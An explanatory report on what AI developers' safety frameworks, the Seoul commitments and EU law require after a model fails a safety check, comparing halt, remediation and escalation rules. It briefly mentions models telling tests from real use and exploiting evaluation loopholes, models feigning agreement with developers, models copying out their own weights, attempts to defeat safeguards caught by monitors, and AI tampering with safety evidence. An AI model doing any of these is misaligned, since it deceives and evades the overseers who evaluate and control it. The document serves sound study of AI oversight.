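# What assessment processes specify should happen after a failed safety check

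## What a failed safety check is and what can follow it

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, and often during training and after release too. Some tests cover dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Others cover the protections around a model or the way it behaves. The companies' own staff, outside testing organisations and government institutes all run these checks. Each check has a standard, which may be a score, a written description of an ability, or an expert's judgement of what is acceptable.

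A check fails when its result misses that standard or is not enough to show that the system meets it. A follow-up rule states in writing what must happen next. Many of the rules for the most capable models are in frontier safety frameworks, the policies that developers publish for handling severe risks. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Following these frameworks is still mostly voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

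### Four kinds of check

A model fails a test for dangerous capability by doing well on it. For example, the 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed tasks that would show early signs of a model replicating itself without human help. A model that reached a 50% success rate across the list would need the next level of protections. This is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger protections. Reaching the threshold does not make a model defective, because the ability may be exactly what the developer wanted. The *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, notes that the same biological skill that speeds up drug discovery can lower the barrier to making a weapon.

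Safety tests seldom show conclusively whether a model has a dangerous ability. A conclusive experiment would have novices try to make and release a real weapon with the model's help, while a control group tried without it, and nobody can run that. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by the analyst Holden Karnofsky, lists substitutes that range from quiz questions in chemistry and biology to laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. Most are deliberately easier than the real task, so a poor score is good evidence that the model cannot do it. A high score is much weaker evidence that it can, because the model may have memorised similar questions from its training data. As models improve, they score well on the easy tests, and the developer can say only that it cannot rule the ability out.

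Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Whether such a result is a failure depends on where the standard puts the burden of proof. An inconclusive test is a failed check if the developer must show that the ability is absent, but a pass if stronger protections apply only once someone has shown that it is present. Inconclusive results are common, and a standard that doesn't assign the burden of proof leaves unclear how to treat them.

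Other checks test safeguards, which are protections against misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model, such as filters, security controls or monitoring. Testers play the attacker, a practice called red teaming, and the safeguard fails if they get through. A pass means that a particular team did not get through with the time and tools it had. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frameworks use two thresholds in sequence. Developers first ask whether the model has the dangerous capability, and then whether the safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A developer can therefore sell a model that crosses the capability threshold without breaking a rule, as long as the remaining risk is acceptable.

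The standard for acceptable risk can change. Some developers compare a model's risk with the level of risk at a fixed date, while others consider only how much risk it adds to what people can already do with rival models. The Forum warns that measuring added risk can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases, each tolerable alone, accumulate.

Tests of a model's own behaviour check whether it tends to use its abilities in ways that neither its users nor its developer want. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) gives the example of a model that copies itself onto other computer systems. Bad results are hard to score because one lapse in ten thousand runs might be noise or the only visible sign of a serious fault. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that no established methods exist for assessing risks from autonomous behaviour. Bengio and colleagues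 found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a model that does well in testing may still misbehave in real use.

Once a model is in use, evidence tends to come from events such as a theft, a run of suspicious requests or a report from an outside researcher, and some harm may already have happened. The developer can update the safeguards, tighten security, temporarily limit access or withdraw the model. Withdrawal is possible only while the developer controls the copies, so a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot withdraw them. Developers can also consider an event alongside a test result when making a decision. OpenAI's August 2026 statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both preliminary evidence about Astra's abilities and a separate security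 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Halt, remediation, escalation or nothing

A halt means stopping or holding back training, internal use or release, in whole or in part. After the Astra result, OpenAI partially halted its work, pausing some internal work on the model while it put stricter safeguards in place, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). Less than a month later, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that a broad release was coming soon, with the strongest cyber tools open only to a limited group of testers.

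Remediation means repairing the fault that a check found, then testing again to see whether the repair worked. After a capability check, the fault is usually a missing protection, since the developer wants to keep the ability. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 were doing this kind of repair. Frameworks commonly require a new analysis of the remaining risk once the new protections are in place.

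Escalation passes the finding to a person or body with more authority, inside or outside the organisation, but does not determine what they will decide. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also builds models, scores each model's risk from 1 to 5. A model at level 4 needs approval from the head of a business unit, and a model at level 5 needs approval from an independent committee.

The remaining possibility is that nothing happens, because no rule exists, the rule doesn't cover the case, or people ignore it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that someone writing a rule in 2020 might well have named deceptive behaviour, or a model feigning agreement with its developer's aims, as grounds for a halt. Models have since done these things or come close, and the post criticises companies for not pausing. Its imagined rule benefits from hindsight, but the example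 shows how a warning sign can go unanswered when nobody has tied a consequence to it. A waiver is different because someone decides to go ahead despite a failed check, whether or not the rules provide for waivers, and can be asked to defend that decision.

### Five questions for any follow-up rule

1. What triggers it?
2. What action follows?
3. Who decides?
4. By when?
5. How does the activity restart, or how does someone make an exception?

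The UK government's 2023 paper proposed a useful test for the trigger, which is that several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met the threshold. The description of the action also needs to include what the action applies to. "Stop" could apply to further training, use by the company's own staff, public release, connecting the model to the internet or other tools, or publishing its weights, and these differ greatly in cost and in how easy they are to reverse.

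An early list of the same kind appears in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals. METR wanted a developer's policy to cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The list is vague about timing. Its "response" item concerns a developer that cannot improve its protections "quickly", and two people could disagree by months about what that means. The developer is to wait until its protections are good enough before restarting, but someone still has to judge when that is.

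### The case for and against deciding in advance

Developers' policies usually state follow-up rules as if-then commitments, under which stated protections must be in place if a model reaches a stated capability. In Karnofsky's primer, the developer also commits to delaying release or development, if necessary, until those protections are in place. In his example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must have no easy way to get such help from it.

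The main reason to decide what follows a failed check before running it is that commercial pressure can bias judgement afterwards. By the time a result arrives, the developer has paid for the training run, customers expect a launch, and a rival may be weeks from releasing something similar. The people who must interpret an ambiguous score then have strong reasons to interpret it favourably. A rule written a year earlier, when nobody knew which model it would affect, leaves them less room to do so, though still some. The Carnegie Endowment primer includes a warning that voluntary commitments will not, in the long run, keep companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and both Karnofsky and METR wanted regulation to follow.

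Setting rules in advance also helps with planning. Strong security takes a long time to build, and Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to sharply increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next level of protections in time. People who disagree about the danger can also agree on a conditional rule. Someone who expects dangerous abilities next year and someone who doubts they will ever come can both sign it, because the sceptic expects it to require little beyond the testing.

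Much of the evidence against fixed triggers comes from the rule-writers. Anthropic acknowledged in its first policy that evaluations for weapons risks are "fundamentally difficult". METR worried about tests that constantly raise false alarms. The UK government thought it unlikely that anyone could yet define a set of observations that would reliably catch every identified risk. A fixed trigger based on a poor test can stop a model that had only memorised the answers, and people then lose whatever medical or scientific use they would have made of it. It can also let through a model whose testers never found the prompt that brought out its real ability. The rule may also guard against the wrong danger, since the risks that get attention today may not be the ones that will matter most. If-then rules are also poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents.

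A rule that makes careful developers halt may also give the lead to careless ones that continue. METR addressed this with an explicit exception. In some scenarios, a developer might continue if it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger from its competitors, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own work was no longer safe, which would probably be embarrassing.

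Unreliable tests are a reason to set a low threshold for action, to accept evidence besides the score, and to revise the tests often. They are a weaker reason to leave the response open, because commercial pressure can most easily sway the decision when a result is ambiguous. Yet a firm consequence will not last long if nobody trusts the test that triggers it, because staff who have seen the test go wrong will look for ways around it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, favours releasing risk-management practices early and revising them repeatedly, as the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. This seems right for new rules, although a developer can also revise a rule when it is about to become inconvenient. It is still uncertain how well the frameworks work in practice. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers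 comply with them, and no standardised external audits.

### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

METR developed the if-then approach in 2023. The AI researcher Paul Christiano supplied much of the intellectual content, and Karnofsky helped to frame it. Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023, thanking ARC Evals for its advice, and METR set out the general idea a week later. Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which it wrote in response to a UK government request. In October, METR edited its text after readers worried that people would take such policies for a substitute for regulation. OpenAI published its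 own first framework before the end of the year.

The UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023, and it issued *Emerging Processes* to accompany them. Under "responsible capability scaling", the document listed the main parts of a follow-up rule: thresholds set in advance, specific protections promised at each threshold, a new assessment of the remaining risk, and named individuals accountable for key decisions. It also suggested that developers prepare for a halt, for instance by warning customers that they might lose access. The government presented these measures as options and required none of them.

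At the next summit, in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to publish a framework, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain what it would do if a model met or exceeded them. The signatories also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the thresholds. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

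This rule is strict about what must happen in the extreme case but looser on the other four questions. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The only deadline is for publishing the framework, so companies have no set time in which to act on a failed check. Work may go ahead if the company assesses that the remaining risk would stay below its threshold. The text contains no waiver for a model above the threshold, but signatories may change their approaches if they publicly explain why. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that other regulatory measures would obviously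 have to accompany it.

The promise covered development as well as release, but the companies' own documents did not always include the part about development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Amazon's framework a score of 25% on whether it would put development on hold. Amazon had stated several times that it would not deploy a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards, but it had not committed to stop developing one. It had also left unclear whether "deployment" included use inside the company.

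## What AI developers' written policies say happens next

The Seoul commitments left each company to set its own thresholds and describe how it would respond if they were crossed. The response to a failed check therefore depends on the wording of each company's policy, often on a single verb. A developer that writes that it "may consider" stopping can still choose to continue, unlike one that writes that it "will" stop.

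OpenAI's rules require a halt for the most dangerous models, while Anthropic promises to delay its work only in certain competitive situations. Otherwise, Anthropic leaves the decision to two executives, who must publish their reasoning.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It aims to prevent harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving someone with basic technical training real help in making a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, that could mean finding and exploiting unknown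 flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first applied the Critical rating in September 2026, to Astra, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it can continue training the model if security controls protect it from theft. For a model with High cyber ability, OpenAI also requires protections against the model's own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale. For a model with High self-improvement ability, OpenAI requires only the security controls.

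At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Taken alone, the word "specified" would let OpenAI resume work once it had written the standard down, before anyone had shown that the model met it. Elsewhere, the framework also requires Critical models to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. A fair reading combines the two conditions, but the framework does not state them together.

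The framework contains no standard for the Critical level. When OpenAI wrote it in April 2025, it had no Critical models and expected to update the document before it did. In August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI was still promising a revision. The instruction to halt is the strictest rule in the document, but it appears in a table column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and "guidelines" is a weak word for such a rule.

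None of this applies until someone decides that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The group also considers how reliable the tests were and any other evidence, so a score above the mark does not by itself mean that the model has crossed the threshold. This protects against false alarms from a bad test, but it also means that nobody outside the company can tell from the scores alone whether the rule applies.

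The same group then reviews the safeguards. It can recommend release, request more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision, including "accepting any residual risks", and the board can reverse it. The policy therefore prohibits releasing a model without adequate safeguards but lets the chief executive decide what counts as adequate.

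The rules are looser once a model is on the market. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it promises to validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. It doesn't promise to restrict or withdraw the model during the review, and it sets no deadline for finishing it. OpenAI also has a fast-track procedure for risks that develop quickly, but that has no time limit either.

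### OpenAI's newer rules

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. It covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If the remaining risk is too high, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented". OpenAI's announcement (2026) calls the older framework "the foundation" of its approach, so both documents apply.

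OpenAI's promise to halt development appears only in the older framework, which it wrote for itself. Under the newer one, which it wrote to satisfy regulators, OpenAI may approve further development and internal use when the risk is acceptable, but it does not commit to stopping either when the risk is unacceptable. The difference is clearest in cybersecurity, where the newer framework's highest tier describes almost exactly the same ability as the older one's Critical level but does not require a halt.

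OpenAI reports that when tests were inconclusive, it has treated models as crossing a threshold if it could not rule that out. It did so again in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its first public warning about Astra. This cautious approach puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold. However, OpenAI describes it as something done "out of an abundance of caution" rather than a commitment, so it could stop without breaking a promise.

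Another provision worth copying requires OpenAI, whenever it accepts a model's remaining risk, to record why and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. A later reviewer can then check whether any of those conditions has occurred instead of reopening the whole decision. The rules on incidents are less detailed. Under OpenAI's internal response plan, teams investigate an incident, contain it and look for the root cause, but the public description gives no time limits except those the law sets for reporting.

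OpenAI's most exact published follow-up rule covers alerts during training and testing. In its August 2026 statement, OpenAI described a monitoring system that checks models' actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it sends an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity".

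This rule has a trigger, an action, people to carry it out and a deadline. It also makes the pause the default, so the activity stops if there is doubt or the investigation is slow. It does not cover who may restart the activity or what they must show first. OpenAI described the arrangement as its "current implementation", which leaves the company free to change the procedure without amending either framework.

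A month later the company went further on paper. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that structured safety documents "should be required" before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, described how the guidelines would work:

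- A colleague outside the project writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it.
- Senior research and safety leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
- If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the company starts a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

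According to Bu, OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice. The guidelines would fill several gaps in the *Preparedness Framework*, which gives nobody on the advisory group a veto and has no plan for a safety argument that fails halfway through training. But "should be required" is OpenAI's view of what ought to happen, and the company was still working on the framework that would make it a rule.

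### Anthropic's published reasons

Anthropic began in 2023 with a commitment to pause, and rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the more demanding industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The lowest of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing filters, access controls and security. The industry recommendation is for developers to make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously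 but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

The highest threshold concerns AI that can automate research. Under Anthropic's definition, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years' worth of normal progress in one. For example, if the computing power developers use and the efficiency of their methods each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years compound to 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold would be roughly an 81-fold gain in a single year.

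Anthropic's policy defines its thresholds much more exactly than the consequences of crossing them. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. For each danger, it has to assess the risk that remains after its protections, discuss whether it has crossed the relevant threshold, say whether it meets the recommended standard, and then explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the "ultimate determination" about releasing or developing models. If Anthropic has crossed a threshold and falls short of the recommended standard, the policy guarantees a published explanation and a decision by these two people, but not a halt. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer.

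Anthropic's reason for this flexibility is that nobody can yet specify which tests will show that a model is dangerous, or which protections will be enough. It found its earlier lists of required controls too rigid for future models. A written argument can include evidence that a fixed test would miss, and critics can attack its weak points. But nobody can tell beforehand which result would make Anthropic stop. About once a year, Anthropic must hire an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, requests one, or if the report covers models above the automated-research threshold and is too heavily redacted for an outsider to judge its conclusions.

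The table organizes these rules by the five questions. "Mandatory" means a commitment without a qualifying phrase, "discretionary" means a commitment that depends on the company's judgement, and "missing" means the rule contains no answer.

| Rule | Trigger | Action | Who decides | Deadline | Restart or exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High level | Model significantly increases an existing danger (discretionary) | No release without sufficient safeguards (mandatory) | Chief executive or delegate; board may reverse (mandatory) | Missing | Release once the chief executive accepts the remaining risk (discretionary) |
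| OpenAI, Critical level | Model creates a new kind of danger (discretionary) | Halt development (mandatory) | As above | Missing | Once OpenAI has specified safeguards to a Critical standard (mandatory) |
| OpenAI, 2026 governance framework | Remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level (discretionary) | No release (mandatory); halt to development (missing) | As in the older framework | Missing | Once further measures sufficiently reduce the risk (mandatory) |
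| OpenAI, training alerts | Likely breach of a critical security boundary (mandatory) | Pause the activity (mandatory in current practice) | Safety, security and research teams | 30 minutes (mandatory) | No pause if the alert is a proven false alarm; restart (missing) |
| Anthropic, general rule | One of four described thresholds (discretionary) | Publish a risk analysis (mandatory); pause (discretionary) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (mandatory) | Report every 3–6 months (mandatory); repair (missing) | Missing |
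| Anthropic, competitor rule | A highly capable model, and rivals that are either behind or safe (discretionary) | Delay "as needed" (mandatory) | As above | Missing | Once its safety case or protections are strong enough, or once it loses a significant lead (mandatory) |

The policies are weakest on deadlines. Apart from the 30-minute alert rule, neither company sets a deadline for acting on a bad result. A model that is not yet in use can wait safely for better safeguards, but one that staff or customers already use continues to create risk while the company decides what to do.

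### When a rival does less

Both companies adjust their rules to what competitors do, but in opposite ways. OpenAI starts with a strict rule that it can relax. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done and assess that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

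Anthropic's policy is flexible by default and stricter when competition allows. It promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving a model above the automated-research threshold. The first is when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

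The two approaches have opposite effects when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI has to keep following its strict rule unless it can prove that a rival is careless. Anthropic is free to continue, because it promises to delay only when it has good evidence that its rivals are behind or careful. It acknowledges that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

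Anthropic defends its position by arguing that if a careful developer paused, careless ones would take the lead. The same worry led METR to allow an exception in 2023. Anthropic adds that the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument's weakness is that every company can make it at once by pointing to the others.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival is meant to prevent such a race to the bottom, but it only slows one down. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards at 4. OpenAI could drop to 5. If another rival then appears at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4. Each time, its safeguards would still be stronger than those of the competitor it was responding to, and each increase in overall risk might look too small to matter.

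Anthropic relies more on scrutiny, which makes its exception harder to use unnoticed. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. If the company judges that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on that comparison, it must also publish what it knows about competitors' protections and what it has done to press for regulation. OpenAI's clause also requires a public admission, but not special board approval.

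### Twelve frameworks compared

SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI developers manage risk, has made the most detailed comparison across the industry. Its *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scores the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and a suggested improvement.

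Overall scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and Cohere, which builds models for businesses, scored lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best practice among the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54%. Companies could therefore make up much of the shortfall by adopting commitments that at least one competitor has already put in writing.

Most of the 12 developers have described how they will decide whether to proceed, but far fewer have committed to a particular decision if the results are bad. Ten scored at least 50% on protocols for go/no-go decisions, which determine whether a company proceeds. On a policy to put development on hold, four scored 50% and the other eight scored 25% or less. Escalation procedures varied widely.

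Vague wording explains part of this. The SaferAI study found that most developers attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps like pausing development, and often leave unclear who has the final say or a veto. The researchers accept that such discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain. They conclude that the frameworks currently work better for companies' own planning than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

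These scores measure what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The study checked mainly whether a commitment was present, so a high score for a go/no-go protocol does not mean that the protocol is strict or that it works. Another team might have scored the same sentences differently, although readers can check the judgements against the published quotations and reasoning. The criteria are also demanding because they come from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents, and the researchers call low scores natural in such a young field.

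Some of the policies are also out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it has since rewritten, and OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* after the study came out. The scores are better evidence of what the industry's policies were generally like in late 2025 than of what any one company promises a year later.

### Naming a safeguard and proving that it works

A policy can list many safeguards without specifying how to tell whether they have failed. For example, a company might promise to filter requests about biological weapons. To test that filter, the company also has to decide how often a skilled attacker may get past it, how much time and money the attacker has, and who measures the results. Without those details, there is no clear line between a pass and a fail, so it is unclear when a follow-up rule applies.

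The benchmark in the SaferAI study pairs a measure of how dangerous the model is with a measure of how well the protections work. When the danger reaches a set level, the protections must reach a matching level, and if they can't, the developer pauses. For example, a company might decide that once a model passes a certain biology test, trained attackers must fail to extract dangerous instructions in 999 out of 1,000 attempts. That number has to come from a decision about how much risk is tolerable, and this is where the frameworks are weakest. All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, and many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

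In its policy, OpenAI commits to choosing, for each safeguard, a way to measure how well it works and a level it must reach. Suggested measures include the effort testers need to break through, the time the company takes to fix a newly discovered weakness, and the share of harmful actions that a monitor catches. The policy gives no required values for these measures, and OpenAI chooses them for each release. The company has also dropped its earlier method of rerunning the dangerous-capability tests on the protected model, which it now calls flawed. A model that has learned to refuse will do badly on such a test even if a determined attacker could talk it out of refusing.

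Anthropic asks for a convincing argument instead of a set of measurements, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would like third parties, ideally regulators, to decide which arguments are good enough. Anthropic also warns that by the time AI can automate research, models may be doing much of the work behind safety assessments. A pass mark can't solve this problem, and Anthropic recommends that developers at that stage consider whether their own AI systems have tampered with key evidence.

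## What laws and government rules require after a failure

A developer that broke its own safety policy used to risk little more than its reputation. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own policy, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can now also tell a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market.

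Requirements after a failed check vary widely. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to hold back an unacceptably risky model, add safeguards and assess it again. The three state laws mostly require companies to publish information and follow their own frameworks. None of these laws requires a halt when a model fails a check, although the first version of New York's law would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

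### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced abilities. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must comply with the Act in some other way. According to the European Commission (2026), most of the relevant companies have signed.

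The Code's rules on failed checks are in its chapter on safety and security, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A signatory first defines its own tiers for each of the main risks. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on what the model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The signatory also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that reaches the next tier.

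It then compares the model with those tiers and leaves a safety margin. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the test, abilities the testers failed to bring out, and attackers who get around the safeguards. Suppose a company decides the risk becomes unacceptable once a model completes half of a set of dangerous tasks. If its testers had only a week, a score of 40% might already be too close.

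After that, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using the model if they determine that its risks are acceptable, and they must justify that conclusion in writing. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, and an inconclusive test is a failed check unless the developer has other evidence that the risk is acceptable.

If the risk is not acceptable, the company must make it acceptable before going ahead. The Code lists three things it has to do:

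1. Keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary".
2. Put further safeguards or security controls in place.
3. Repeat the whole assessment, from identifying the risks to deciding whether they are acceptable.

The same steps apply if the company can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

The Code therefore requires both a halt and remediation, and contains no waiver. Executives decide what is acceptable, as they do under OpenAI's and Anthropic's own policies, but the Code requires them to apply criteria that the company wrote down and justified beforehand.

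The company still writes those criteria and judges its own model against them. It can also revise them, as long as it records how and why. The Code sets no deadline for the repair. It is also unclear whether the halt applies to development or only to release, because the general rule covers both but the first of the three steps concerns only the market. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework rules out only release, but a regulator could reasonably read the Code as requiring more.

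After release, the company has to keep checking whether its reasons for accepting the risks still hold. By the time the model goes on sale, the company normally gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which they no longer would be. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report and do a full new assessment. It should finish within "a reasonable amount of time", which could mean days or months.

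The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much more exact. A company normally has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems, 10 days for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. In its first report, the company must describe what it has done or intends to do about the incident, but the Code sets no deadline for taking those steps.

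### What the Commission can order

The Code relies on companies to act on their own bad results, but the European Commission can also step in. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, it may "request" that a company comply with its duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also request new safeguards if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme of these measures.

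The European Commission can fine a company that ignores a request. Its *Article 101* page puts the maximum fine at 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The company has a right to be heard before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

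Before requesting anything, the AI Office can open a formal dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. The resulting follow-up rule is written after the failure, when both sides know what went wrong, so it can be much more specific than anything a company could write in advance. The disadvantage is that the company negotiates it while its model may still be on sale.

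These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, but the Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where discussions are not enough. This approach is sensible while the rules are new, but it also means that a bad result may lead to months of private talks before anyone else hears about it.

The Commission also needs enough experts to challenge a company's account of its model. The independent experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also wanted the Commission's hiring to be more like that of Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays significantly more than usual government salaries and has hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

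The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model covers only the model's availability on the market. For a model that is still in training or used only inside the developer's company, the Commission would have to rely on its more general power to request safeguards.

### High-risk systems in the EU

A separate part of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety feature in a machine. The law sets the standard for these systems, and companies can't choose their own tiers.

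The duty to act is also stricter. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a company that has "reason to consider" that its system breaks the rules must "immediately" bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Reason to suspect a fault is enough, so a company can't avoid the duty by leaving an investigation unfinished. It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must immediately investigate the cause and inform the authorities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* puts the maximum fine for breaking the duties on high-risk systems at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

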